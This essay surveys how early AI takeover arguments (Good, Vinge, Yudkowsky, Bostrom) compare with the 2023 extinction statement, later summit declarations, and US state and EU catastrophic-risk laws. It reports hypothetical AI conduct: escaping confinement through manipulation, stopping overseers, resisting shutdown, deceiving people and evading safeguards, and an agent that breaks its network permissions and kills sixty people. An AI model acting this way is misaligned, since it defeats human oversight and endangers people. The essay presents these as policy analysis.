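# Which AI risk claims became mainstream and which stayed fringe

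## The early claims, and what counts as mainstream

The idea that artificial intelligence (AI) might endanger humanity is nearly as old as the computer. Between 1965 and 2014, a handful of writers argued that machines would come to design better machines, and that the resulting superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task) would gain overwhelming power. They concluded that humanity would probably lose control of its future or die out. For most of that period, few people outside a small circle took the argument seriously. Since 2023, governments, AI companies and leading researchers have endorsed similar but milder statements.

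### Four writers and one argument

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, supplied the first step. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966, usually dated to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine before the end of the twentieth century. Good was hopeful at this stage. His opening sentence says that human survival depends on building the machine early, and he raises the danger only in a condition, that the machine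 be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He changed his mind late in life. The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, quotes a 1998 biographical note in which Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, thought Good had described the runaway correctly but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He called it the Singularity, a point past which existing models of the future stop working. Much of the essay argues that nobody could prevent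 or contain it. Vinge thought that if a government banned the technology, someone else would get it first. He also thought that locking the machine up would fail. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, and suggested that over some years of their own time they would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set them free. He was much less definite about the outcome, calling human extinction "one possibility" and perhaps not the scariest.

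Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 (it has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute since 2012). Yudkowsky (2006) drafted a chapter on AI for the academic volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2008, and noted there that he could find no major works on the subject to cite. He argued that people misjudge AI because they picture it as a kind of person. In his view, human minds occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds, and the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is very small compared with the range from amoeba to human. He thought machine intelligence would most probably advance in sharp jumps. After such a jump, he argued, an AI might acquire its own molecular-scale manufacturing in about a week, and could then rearrange the matter around it, including people, for whatever purpose it had, even without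 any hostility. The Singularity Institute's short summary of its position likewise traced the danger to competition for the scarce resources that humans need to survive, and dismissed talk of a robot rebellion as science fiction.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, gathered these ideas in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, by the philosopher Gregor Betz (2017), sets out the book's central argument premise by premise. Two premises support the claim that superintelligence is a serious possibility this century. There are several technical routes to it, and intelligent systems can help to improve themselves. Three more premises lead from there to a takeover. A superintelligence would have the means to take control of every resource on Earth. Its intelligence would not determine its goals, so a supremely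 capable system could pursue an aim that people find worthless (Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis"). And agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation, a thesis called instrumental convergence. Bostrom's best-known illustration, retold in a history of the field, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), is a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible. It would have reason to convert the Earth into a paperclip factory and to stop its overseers from interfering, since interference would mean fewer paperclips.

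The four contributions form one argument: AI improves itself, gains overwhelming power, has goals that differ from ours, and humanity loses everything. The steps depend on one another. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would probably let one party dominate the world; without them, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional. The third step also needs further support, because the orthogonality thesis establishes only that a superintelligence *could* have goals at odds with ours, not that it probably would. A reader who accepts the intelligence explosion but doubts the later steps can still be optimistic. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, as Burden et al. recount, predicted that the singularity would come in 2045 and expected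 humanity to benefit from it.

### Strong claims and the weak claim

A strong claim, here, is an early claim in its original form. Four of them need separate definitions, because each has had its own career since:

- The intelligence explosion: AI systems will build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn (recursive self-improvement), and AI progress will accelerate so sharply that human intelligence falls far behind.
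- Decisive strategic advantage: the first actor to reach superintelligence, whether a group of people or the AI itself, will have a lead large enough to dominate the world.
- Loss of control: superintelligent systems will act outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily reverse.
- Near-certain doom: superintelligence built by present methods would almost certainly kill everyone.

The last of these claims came later, and none of the four writers made it in that form in the works described above. Betz concludes from Bostrom's book that existential catastrophe is "a plausible *default* outcome" of a superintelligence explosion, which is itself only "a serious possibility". The Singularity Institute declined to predict whether things would go well or badly, because intervening would be pointless if the outcome were settled. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares,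 2025) states the full-strength version in its title. That version still belongs with the early claims because it is the old argument with most of the hedges removed.

The weak claim is that AI poses a risk of catastrophe serious enough to be a priority.

Anyone who accepts near-certain doom has to accept the weak claim as well, at least if something can still be done, but accepting the weak claim doesn't commit anyone to near-certain doom. A homeowner who is sure her house will burn down this winter has every reason to install a smoke alarm, but most people who install one expect no fire. Similarly, a signature on a statement about AI risk doesn't show how likely the signer thinks doom is. In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Yudkowsky and Soares signed it too, though they considered it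 "a severe understatement".

(It is the doom claim that entails the weak claim. The other strong claims do not do so one at a time: the Good of 1965 was certain that ultraintelligent machines would set off an explosion and thought that humanity needed them.)

The positions between these two poles differ in several ways. People who say they "believe in AI risk" may disagree about whether a catastrophe could or will happen, how likely it is, how fast events would move, who would end up with the power, and how many people would die.

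The first two are easy to confuse. "Could" can mean one chance in a thousand or nine in ten, so a speaker who moves from "will" to "could" has not told anyone what probability he now has in mind. The same author may also be firm about one step and tentative about the next. Vinge wrote that if the Singularity can happen, it will, and a few pages later listed extinction as a possibility. Kathleen Miles, explaining Bostrom's view to general readers in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, wrote that AI could "take over and possibly kill all or many humans". The words "could", "possibly" and "all or many" each soften that claim separately.

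On speed, Vinge wondered what the world would look like a month or two, or a day or two, after the event. Bostrom was more careful. According to *Superintelligence 6*, another post from the same reading group, he judged a fast or medium transition to superintelligence likely and would not exclude a slow one; the post's author was not persuaded even of that. Power might go to the AI itself, to the company or state that runs it, or to no single winner. Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, and people could hold such an advantage as well as machines. These futures are very different, and someone could fear one without fearing the others.

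The number of deaths is an imperfect scale because "existential catastrophe" does not always mean that everyone dies. Betz uses it to mean the extinction of human civilization. Burden et al. include any outcome comparable to extinction in moral significance, which can include futures where people survive under conditions nobody would choose. Vinge had such futures in mind when he compared the position of humans after the Singularity with that of animals now.

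A claim can weaken on one of these scales and stay the same on another. The signatories of the 2023 statement still warned of extinction, the top of the scale for deaths, but they gave no probability or speed and did not say who would gain power.

### How far an endorsement goes, and whose it is

Institutions, like individuals, can endorse a claim more or less fully. It is useful to distinguish four grades.

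At the lowest grade, an institution names the risk by putting it on an agenda or in a list, without taking a position. *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a book chapter about Bostrom's institute, credits the institute's researchers with bringing superintelligent AI into the headquarters of the United Nations. Getting a hearing there is an achievement, but delegates can hear about a risk without believing in it. At the next grade, an institution warns of the risk in its own voice. The scientists who signed the 2023 statement did this collectively, and Elon Musk had done so individually years earlier, when he called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

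The third grade is to act on the risk, by spending money, changing plans or making rules. The Singularity Institute did this when it stopped trying to hasten advanced AI and turned to the safety problems such AI would pose. A legislature that required developers to assess catastrophic risks would be acting at the same grade, but would affect far more people. The highest grade is for an institution to call the outcome likely. Yudkowsky and Soares do so without reservation, as leaders of the organization that grew out of the Singularity Institute.

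These grades measure an institution's commitment, and a higher grade does not imply a higher probability of catastrophe. Homeowners buy insurance against events they think improbable. A government could likewise sensibly legislate against an AI catastrophe even if its ministers privately put the chance at one in a hundred. Action does show that an institution takes the risk seriously enough to commit resources to it, which a warning alone may not. It also matters which claim the institution has endorsed. An institution that makes rules about catastrophic risk endorses the weak claim, but its rules may not mention the intelligence explosion.

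There is also no single mainstream. Governments, AI companies, AI researchers and the public know different things and have different reasons to speak or keep quiet. Governments have to weigh AI against their other priorities. Companies see their own systems most closely, but they have a financial interest in what others believe about those systems. Researchers are best placed to judge the technical steps of the argument, though knowing how to build current systems doesn't fully qualify them to forecast later ones. The public mostly learns about AI risk secondhand.

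These audiences have disagreed sharply. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a 2015 profile of Bostrom, describes the reception of *Superintelligence*. The book was a best-seller. Musk promoted it, and Bill Gates recommended it and said he could not understand people who saw no problem. According to the profile, those people tended to work in AI. Many prominent researchers found Bostrom's basic views implausible, or thought them a distraction from nearer benefits and dilemmas, at a time when AI systems could barely guide a robot to open a door. Eight years later, the signatories of the extinction statement included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most decorated scientists in the field. This was a large shift among researchers, but it was toward the weak claim and does not show that the sceptics of 2015 came to accept Bostrom's argument.

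A claim is mainstream with a given audience when much of that audience endorses it at one of the four grades, and fringe when hardly anyone does. "Fringe" here describes only how much support a claim has, so a fringe claim can still be true. The astronomer Martin Rees used the word in *Our Final Century* (2003), where he placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" and compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture. Burden et al., who take the risks seriously, consider his scepticism reasonable for its time, because the early writers had neither a formal framework nor observations to support such grand claims. Such evidence may or may not appear later, regardless of how many people believe the claims. The early writers gave few dates. Good's deadline passed without an ultraintelligent machine, while Vinge's outer limit, 2030, is still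 ahead.

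## The 2023 statement that extinction risk should be a global priority

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement with several hundred signatures. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." This is the best-known form of the weak claim, and a useful point of comparison for the official texts that followed.

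### How the sentence came about

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, started the project. He later explained why to a Canadian parliamentary committee. He was already worried about extinction when he entered the field, and hoped to find that the experts had good reasons not to be. Instead, he found that almost nobody was thinking about it. For most of his career, he said, the subject was "taboo", and researchers feared for their jobs if they brought it up.

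In the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety said it wanted to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts took them seriously. Something is common knowledge only if people also know that others know it. A researcher who worries about extinction but expects her colleagues to think her a crank will keep quiet, and her silence helps persuade other worried researchers that they are alone. A public list of respected names can break this cycle because everyone can see it and knows that everyone else can too.

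Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, similarly described the release to the New York Times as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had so far voiced their concerns only in private (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). The organizers first showed the sentence to a few well-known researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak more freely. It then reached the major AI companies, where some employees signed.

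More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of its release. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook; and professors from Chinese universities. The Center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. Some signers came from other fields, including the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and the environmentalist Bill McKibben.

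Meta was the most conspicuous absence. None of its leaders signed, and neither did its chief AI researcher, Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award (the highest honour in computer science) with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

Both supporters and critics of the statement claimed to speak for a silent group. Hendrycks told Roose that even people in the AI community mistakenly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", and that many people voiced concerns privately. The Stanford computer scientist Christopher Manning thought that a large, quiet majority of the field was busy building useful software and did not share those concerns. The list of signatures can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't show who declined to sign.

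### Why it was kept to 22 words

Two months earlier, another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, had published a longer letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, but few of them worked at the leading AI companies. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

Hendrycks kept the statement to a single sentence. He told Fortune that longer statements can bury their core message and that "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). He told Roose that he had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". He hoped to unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about the nature of the danger or what to do about it.

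Altman signed the statement, which left out the March letter's call for a pause. He had objected to the pause itself, so removing it very likely helped, though it is hard to separate the effect of the shorter text from everything else that happened that spring, including Hinton's departure from Google. Meyer, more cynically, thought the statement appealed to AI executives because it made their technology sound powerful and left them free to do as they liked. Musk had signed the March letter but was not on the new list when it came out.

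### What a signer commits to

"Mitigating" a risk means reducing it, so both people who want better safety tests and people who want to halt AI development can sign the statement. The word does exclude fatalists, who think nothing can be done.

"The risk of extinction from AI" is the strongest phrase in the sentence. Extinction means that everyone dies, which is a far more specific fear than mass unemployment or widespread false news. The definite article in "the risk" presupposes that a risk exists, but that risk need not be large. With about eight billion people alive, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of eight million lives, which on most views is enough to justify a priority. The words "from AI" leave the cause open, covering both a system that escapes human control and a terrorist who uses an obedient system to design a pathogen.

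Because the statement says "a global priority" rather than "the global priority", a signer may think that climate change or poverty matters more. The word "global" suggests that no country can deal with the problem alone, and Hendrycks made the same point in the press release by drawing a comparison with international cooperation on nuclear weapons.

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war could mean modestly that AI belongs among the dangers governments plan for, or more boldly that the danger from AI is about as great as that from nuclear war. The sentence supports only the modest reading, because it compares priorities and not the sizes of the risks. The Center blurred this difference in the headline of its own press release, which put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Even the bolder reading implies little about the probability of extinction, since someone can regard nuclear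 war as a dreadful threat without expecting it to kill everyone.

At least one signer overlooked the word "extinction". The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement and was surprised by the headlines. Two days after its release, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*: "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had thought he was agreeing that AI belonged with pandemics and nuclear weapons as something "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He conceded that he should have paid attention to "extinction", and added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

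Schneier's case makes it harder to treat the list of signers as a poll. Taken literally, the statement commits its signers to the view that AI poses a real risk of extinction, but Schneier signed it and denied that there was one. Nobody knows how many others read it as he did. He may well be unusual, since few people sign a 22-word text without noticing the word "extinction", but his example shows that a signature is imperfect evidence that the signer believes the risk is even real.

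The statement gives no probability, date, mechanism or remedy, so people who disagreed widely on any of these could still sign it. On dates, for example, Krueger told the Canadian committee that superintelligent AI was about five years away if nobody intervened. The researchers Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan guessed that most signatories thought runaway AI was still a way off and would take a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee. Schneier quoted their passage with approval.

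### Ng's question and the dispute about present harms

A week after the statement's release, Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher and teacher, wrote in *Existential Risk?* (2023) that he respected Hinton and Bengio but did not understand how AI could lead to human extinction. He accepted that AI carries risks such as bias, inaccurate outputs, job losses and concentrated power, but he did not think any of these would lead to extinction, and he expected the overall effect of AI to be hugely beneficial. He promised to talk to people who disagreed and to report back.

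The statement was deliberately written without an explanation of how AI could cause extinction, but its supporters offered more than one elsewhere. Krueger told the committee, roughly as Yudkowsky and Bostrom had argued, that developers can instil goals in an AI system only approximately, and that even a small error might lead a superintelligent system to divert the resources that people need to survive. This argument depends on superintelligence being developed, and Ng had no reason to accept that it would be.

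In a newsletter published a week after the statement, the Center for AI Safety offered a different route. It argued that AI development meets the three conditions for natural selection: there are many different systems, later versions inherit features of earlier ones, and the most successful versions spread fastest. On this account, companies under competitive pressure will favour systems that do more without human help. Systems that seek power or resist being switched off would also have an advantage, "even to the detriment of humanity". The argument does not require a sudden leap in intelligence or a single all-powerful machine, but it ends with people losing influence, which falls short of extinction.

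So Ng's question received partial answers, each resting on premises he could reasonably doubt. His failure to see a path to extinction doesn't prove that none exists, though it is a fair reason for him to keep his own estimate low. He argued less convincingly when he endorsed the investor Marc Andreessen's point that new technologies, from elevators to cars, have always caused moral panics. Past false alarms should make people cautious about the next alarm, but they don't show that this one is false. Ng himself noticed that, unlike in earlier panics, prominent scientists were among the worried.

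Other critics were more concerned with the claim's effects than with whether it was true. The computational linguist Emily Bender, whom Meyer quoted, wanted people to worry about the real harms companies were doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet" (the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films). Ng relayed her list of those harms, which included discrimination, surveillance, data theft and the exploitation of workers. He also cited an article in The Atlantic by Matteo Wong, who called AI doomerism "a decoy". Ng added that regulators who spend time trying to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons have less time for privacy or antitrust rules, which would cost technology companies money.

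The organizers denied that people had to choose between addressing present harms and reducing extinction risk. In their press release, they called it "crucial" to address the harms already being felt, and Hendrycks pointed out that pandemics had not been on the public's radar before COVID-19. The Center argued in its newsletter that some remedies serve both purposes. It took two examples from an open letter by the AI Now Institute, a research group best known for its work on present harms. One was to make developers legally liable for the damage their systems cause, whether it involves copyright infringement or chemical weapons, and the other was to ensure that people can override an AI system's decisions.

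McKibben had spent decades trying to direct public attention to the climate, so he had the most to lose if that attention is limited. When Meyer asked him about this, he replied that the world had ignored climate warnings 35 years earlier and that he was "always hopeful that we might actually address one of these challenges in timely fashion".

The Center's reply is convincing for remedies that really are shared, but less so for things that can't be shared, such as a regulator's time or space on a newspaper's front page. The critics' point about these can at least be tested. If talk of extinction pushed other concerns aside, there should be some sign of it in official texts written after May 2023.

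### The claim in official language

Governments' first reactions were quick and cautious. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". According to the Center for AI Safety, the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction risk only a few months earlier. By the time of the statement, the Biden administration had a research plan that called for more work on the "existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence" (AI that can match or exceed human performance across a wide variety of tasks).

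Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the full 22-word statement to the European Parliament in September 2023 and attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). Just before quoting it, she said that people should not underestimate "the very real threats". She then proposed an international panel on the risks and benefits of AI, modelled on the one that advises governments about climate change. She also urged lawmakers to finish the EU's AI Act, but that law was already in progress before the statement was published, so it wasn't a response to it.

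Seven weeks later, the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration describes "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most capable AI models, but does not use the word "extinction".

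The Bletchley wording was weaker than the 2023 statement on the severity of the risk but more specific about its causes. Catastrophe is a broader category than extinction, so everyone who accepts the 2023 statement can accept the Bletchley wording, and so can a government that fears a devastating cyberattack but doesn't believe that humanity might die out. The governments named deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. They also singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern.

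At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the language again became milder and more specific. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources republished with a longer statement by ministers, contains neither "catastrophic" nor "extinction". The ministers wrote of "severe risks", but described them in more detail than any of their predecessors had. They said AI models might help people outside governments make chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting around safeguards, or copying and adapting themselves without permission. These examples partly answer Ng's question, although the ministers presented them as routes to severe harm and did not connect them with human extinction. China had joined the Bletchley declaration but signed neither Seoul text.

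The third meeting, the AI Action Summit, took place in Paris in February 2025. In *Leaked*, the news site Transformer published a draft of the closing statement and reported that it "barely mentions AI risks"; experts called it a wasted opportunity. The final title, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, indicates the emphasis. According to Business Standard, 58 countries signed it, along with the European Union and the African Union. The United States and Britain refused, though their refusal doesn't show that they wanted tougher language about catastrophe.

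All the major powers were back at the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. Bhavsar counted 88 countries behind the declaration, including the United States, China and Britain (*AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). In its opening lines, the participants committed themselves to the "welfare for all, happiness of all" and to sharing the benefits of AI (Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026). The themes Bhavsar reported include access to AI resources, economic growth, and secure and trusted systems, but not catastrophe. The Indian government announced separate voluntary commitments addressing frontier AI safety alongside the declaration, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

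| Text | Backers | Most serious language | Grade of endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| von der Leyen's speech, September 2023 | President of the European Commission | "extinction", quoted from the signers | Names extinction; warns of "very real threats" |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Warns |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 (Department of Industry, Science and Resources) | 27 countries and the EU | "severe risks" | Warns, with some action |
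| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | Risks "barely" mentioned in the draft (Transformer) | Names risks at most |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries, by Bhavsar's count | Secure and trusted systems | Names risks at most |

The grade for Seoul is the most debatable. The ministers promised to identify thresholds beyond which the risks from an AI model would be severe, and the leaders supported the creation of AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced systems. Funding such institutes is a way of acting on a risk. But the ministers did not mention extinction, so they can hardly be said to have acted on it, and the thresholds were still a plan.

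The growing number of countries may partly explain why the language weakened, because every additional government can object to a strong word. But "catastrophic" disappeared at Seoul, where slightly fewer governments signed than at Bletchley and China, whose agreement might have been the hardest to obtain, was not among them. The choice of host and theme probably mattered as well. Britain had called a summit about safety, while the French and Indian hosts wanted to talk about inclusion and development.

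The summits also provide some evidence on whether extinction crowded out other concerns. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, think the catastrophic narrative is already shaping policy and creating political "lock-in effects", and they give von der Leyen's speech as an example. The speech is a good example of influence, but lock-in is harder to find in what followed. The Bletchley governments listed fairness, bias, privacy and transparency before they turned to the most capable models, and called all these issues "critically important". By 2025, catastrophe had dropped out of the closing statements. Declarations are a poor measure of where legislators and officials spend their time, though, and the critics may still be right about that.

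Since von der Leyen's speech, the starkest warnings in official settings have tended to come from invited speakers. On 23 September 2026 Altman and Amodei, who had both signed the 2023 statement, briefed the UN Security Council. The Associated Press (September 2026) covered the meeting under a headline that begins *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* By hearing the executives' warning, the Council, which is responsible for international peace, put the danger on its agenda. That still counts only as naming a risk, the lowest grade on the scale used here.

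Krueger also spoke as a witness when he told Canadian legislators that AI could cause human extinction, so his testimony does not show that Parliament shares his view. His own position has hardened since 2023, when he asked only that extinction risk be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He told the committee that slowing or pausing AI should be "the number one foreign policy priority of every nation", and Krueger (2026) is titled *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*.

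## Catastrophic risk as laws define it

The governments that met at Bletchley could warn of "catastrophic" harm without defining it, because nobody would have to enforce their declaration. A legislature that wants to fine a company needs a definition that a court can apply. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition, which includes a minimum number of casualties. The European Union regulates the same kind of company without setting such a minimum.

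### One definition in three states

California acted first, with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places its strictest requirements on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

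AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, gives the definition. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

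- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Summaries of the law tend to blur this definition. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the threshold as "50 or more" people and lists the casualty count alongside the three kinds of conduct, as if any one of the four were enough. The statute requires both the harm and the conduct, and its casualty threshold is more than 50. It doesn't count a fall in share prices as property damage. It also excludes harm from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, and harm from lawful activity by the federal government, so a lawful military strike planned with AI would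 fall outside the definition whatever the death toll.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set a higher threshold for "critical harm" than California's law, at 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the old definition with California's. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* matches the other two almost word for word.

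California's figure also changed. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee describes an earlier draft of SB 53 with a threshold of more than 100 people, while a later Assembly analysis gives more than 50. Since legislators halved the figure between drafts, they were probably deciding how much the law should cover rather than making a scientific estimate of where catastrophe begins.

### The European approach

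The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", which the online edition at artificialintelligenceact.eu defines as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the European market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights "or the society as a whole". The harm must be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. The definition doesn't set a minimum number of deaths or a minimum financial loss.

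The Act defines "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). This allows for the reasoning behind the 2023 statement, that even a small chance of an enormous loss deserves attention. The American definition has no such formula.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way for companies to meet their duties under the Act. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of its safety chapter. Signing is voluntary, but the duties bind companies either way, as the drafters explained in a statement on the code's website. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. They must keep reducing these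 risks until they are acceptable. ALLAI (2025) notes that the code's longer list of possible harms includes major accidents and damage to democratic processes, which the American definition leaves out.

| Text | Harms counted | Numerical threshold | Loss of control listed? | Main duties of developers | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Deaths, serious injuries, property damage | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion, in one incident | Yes | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish risk assessments for new models; report critical incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
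| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same | Same | Yes | As in California, but report within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | Same | Yes | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | None | Not in the definition | Assess and reduce systemic risks | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models |
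| EU code of practice | As in the Act, with four risks always assessed | None | Yes | Keep risks acceptable; send a safety report before release; report serious incidents | Published July 2025; voluntary |

### An incident that kills sixty people

Suppose a company gives a routine maintenance job to an AI agent built on a large frontier developer's model. The agent breaks out of the part of the network where it has permission to work, gets into a power grid's control system and causes a blackout. Sixty hospital patients die, and the property damage is well below $1 billion.

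Under California's law, the deaths exceed the threshold and come from a single incident. The agent evaded its user's control, and it probably also carried out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight. If the risk was foreseeable and material beforehand, the blackout is a catastrophic risk that has materialized. This makes it a "critical safety incident", which the developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If more people are in imminent danger, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

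The developer would have to report the incident even if only one patient had died. The list of critical safety incidents separately includes loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims.

New York and Illinois would reach the same result once their laws take effect, but would require the report within 72 hours. Sixty deaths alone would not have counted as critical harm under New York's original threshold. In Europe, officials would have to judge whether the blackout had a significant impact on the European market, which seems easy to show if the grid was European. A company that had signed the code would also have to report. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it would have two days if the disruption to critical infrastructure was serious and irreversible.

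The answer can change if sixty people die in another way. If an AI model miscalculated a safe pressure at a chemical plant, engineers checked and approved its figure, and the plant exploded, the state definition wouldn't cover the explosion. The model didn't help anyone make a weapon, and it didn't act without oversight or evade control. The state definition also wouldn't cover sixty people who died separately over a year after following the same bad medical advice from a chatbot. The European definition could cover both cases, since it includes harm to public health and safety from any cause specific to the most capable models. If terrorists killed sixty people with a nerve agent, the state definition would apply only if the model had given expert-level help that wasn't already available elsewhere.

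The three state laws require a large developer to publish its framework, follow it, report incidents and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. None of them makes it an offence to cause the sixty deaths. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can fine one up to $3 million for repeat violations. Victims' families could still sue under ordinary liability law, which the new statutes leave in place.

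### From fifty casualties to extinction

The world's population is roughly 160 million times the 50-person threshold in the state laws. Fifty-one serious injuries and no deaths would exceed that threshold, and a bad train crash can cause that many. The definition also covers extinction, as long as it results from a single incident of one of the three kinds. It wouldn't cover the gradual loss of human influence that the Center for AI Safety described in 2023, because that process could happen without any single disaster.

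California's legislators lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50, which made the law stricter because it covers more incidents. The change also weakened the claim behind the law, since a legislator can vote for it without believing that AI could harm as many people. Someone who worries about a chemical attack on a train station can support the law and still consider extinction absurd. The phrase "foreseeable and material" excludes far-fetched dangers but doesn't indicate how probable a catastrophe is.

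A legislature can also define a risk without claiming that it exists. The findings at the start of SB 53 are a better guide to what California's legislature believes, and they are cautious. The legislature wrote that, without careful development, "there is concern" that advanced AI "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks". This asserts that people are concerned and, at most, that catastrophe is possible. Another finding hedges twice, referring to advances that "could pose potential catastrophic risk".

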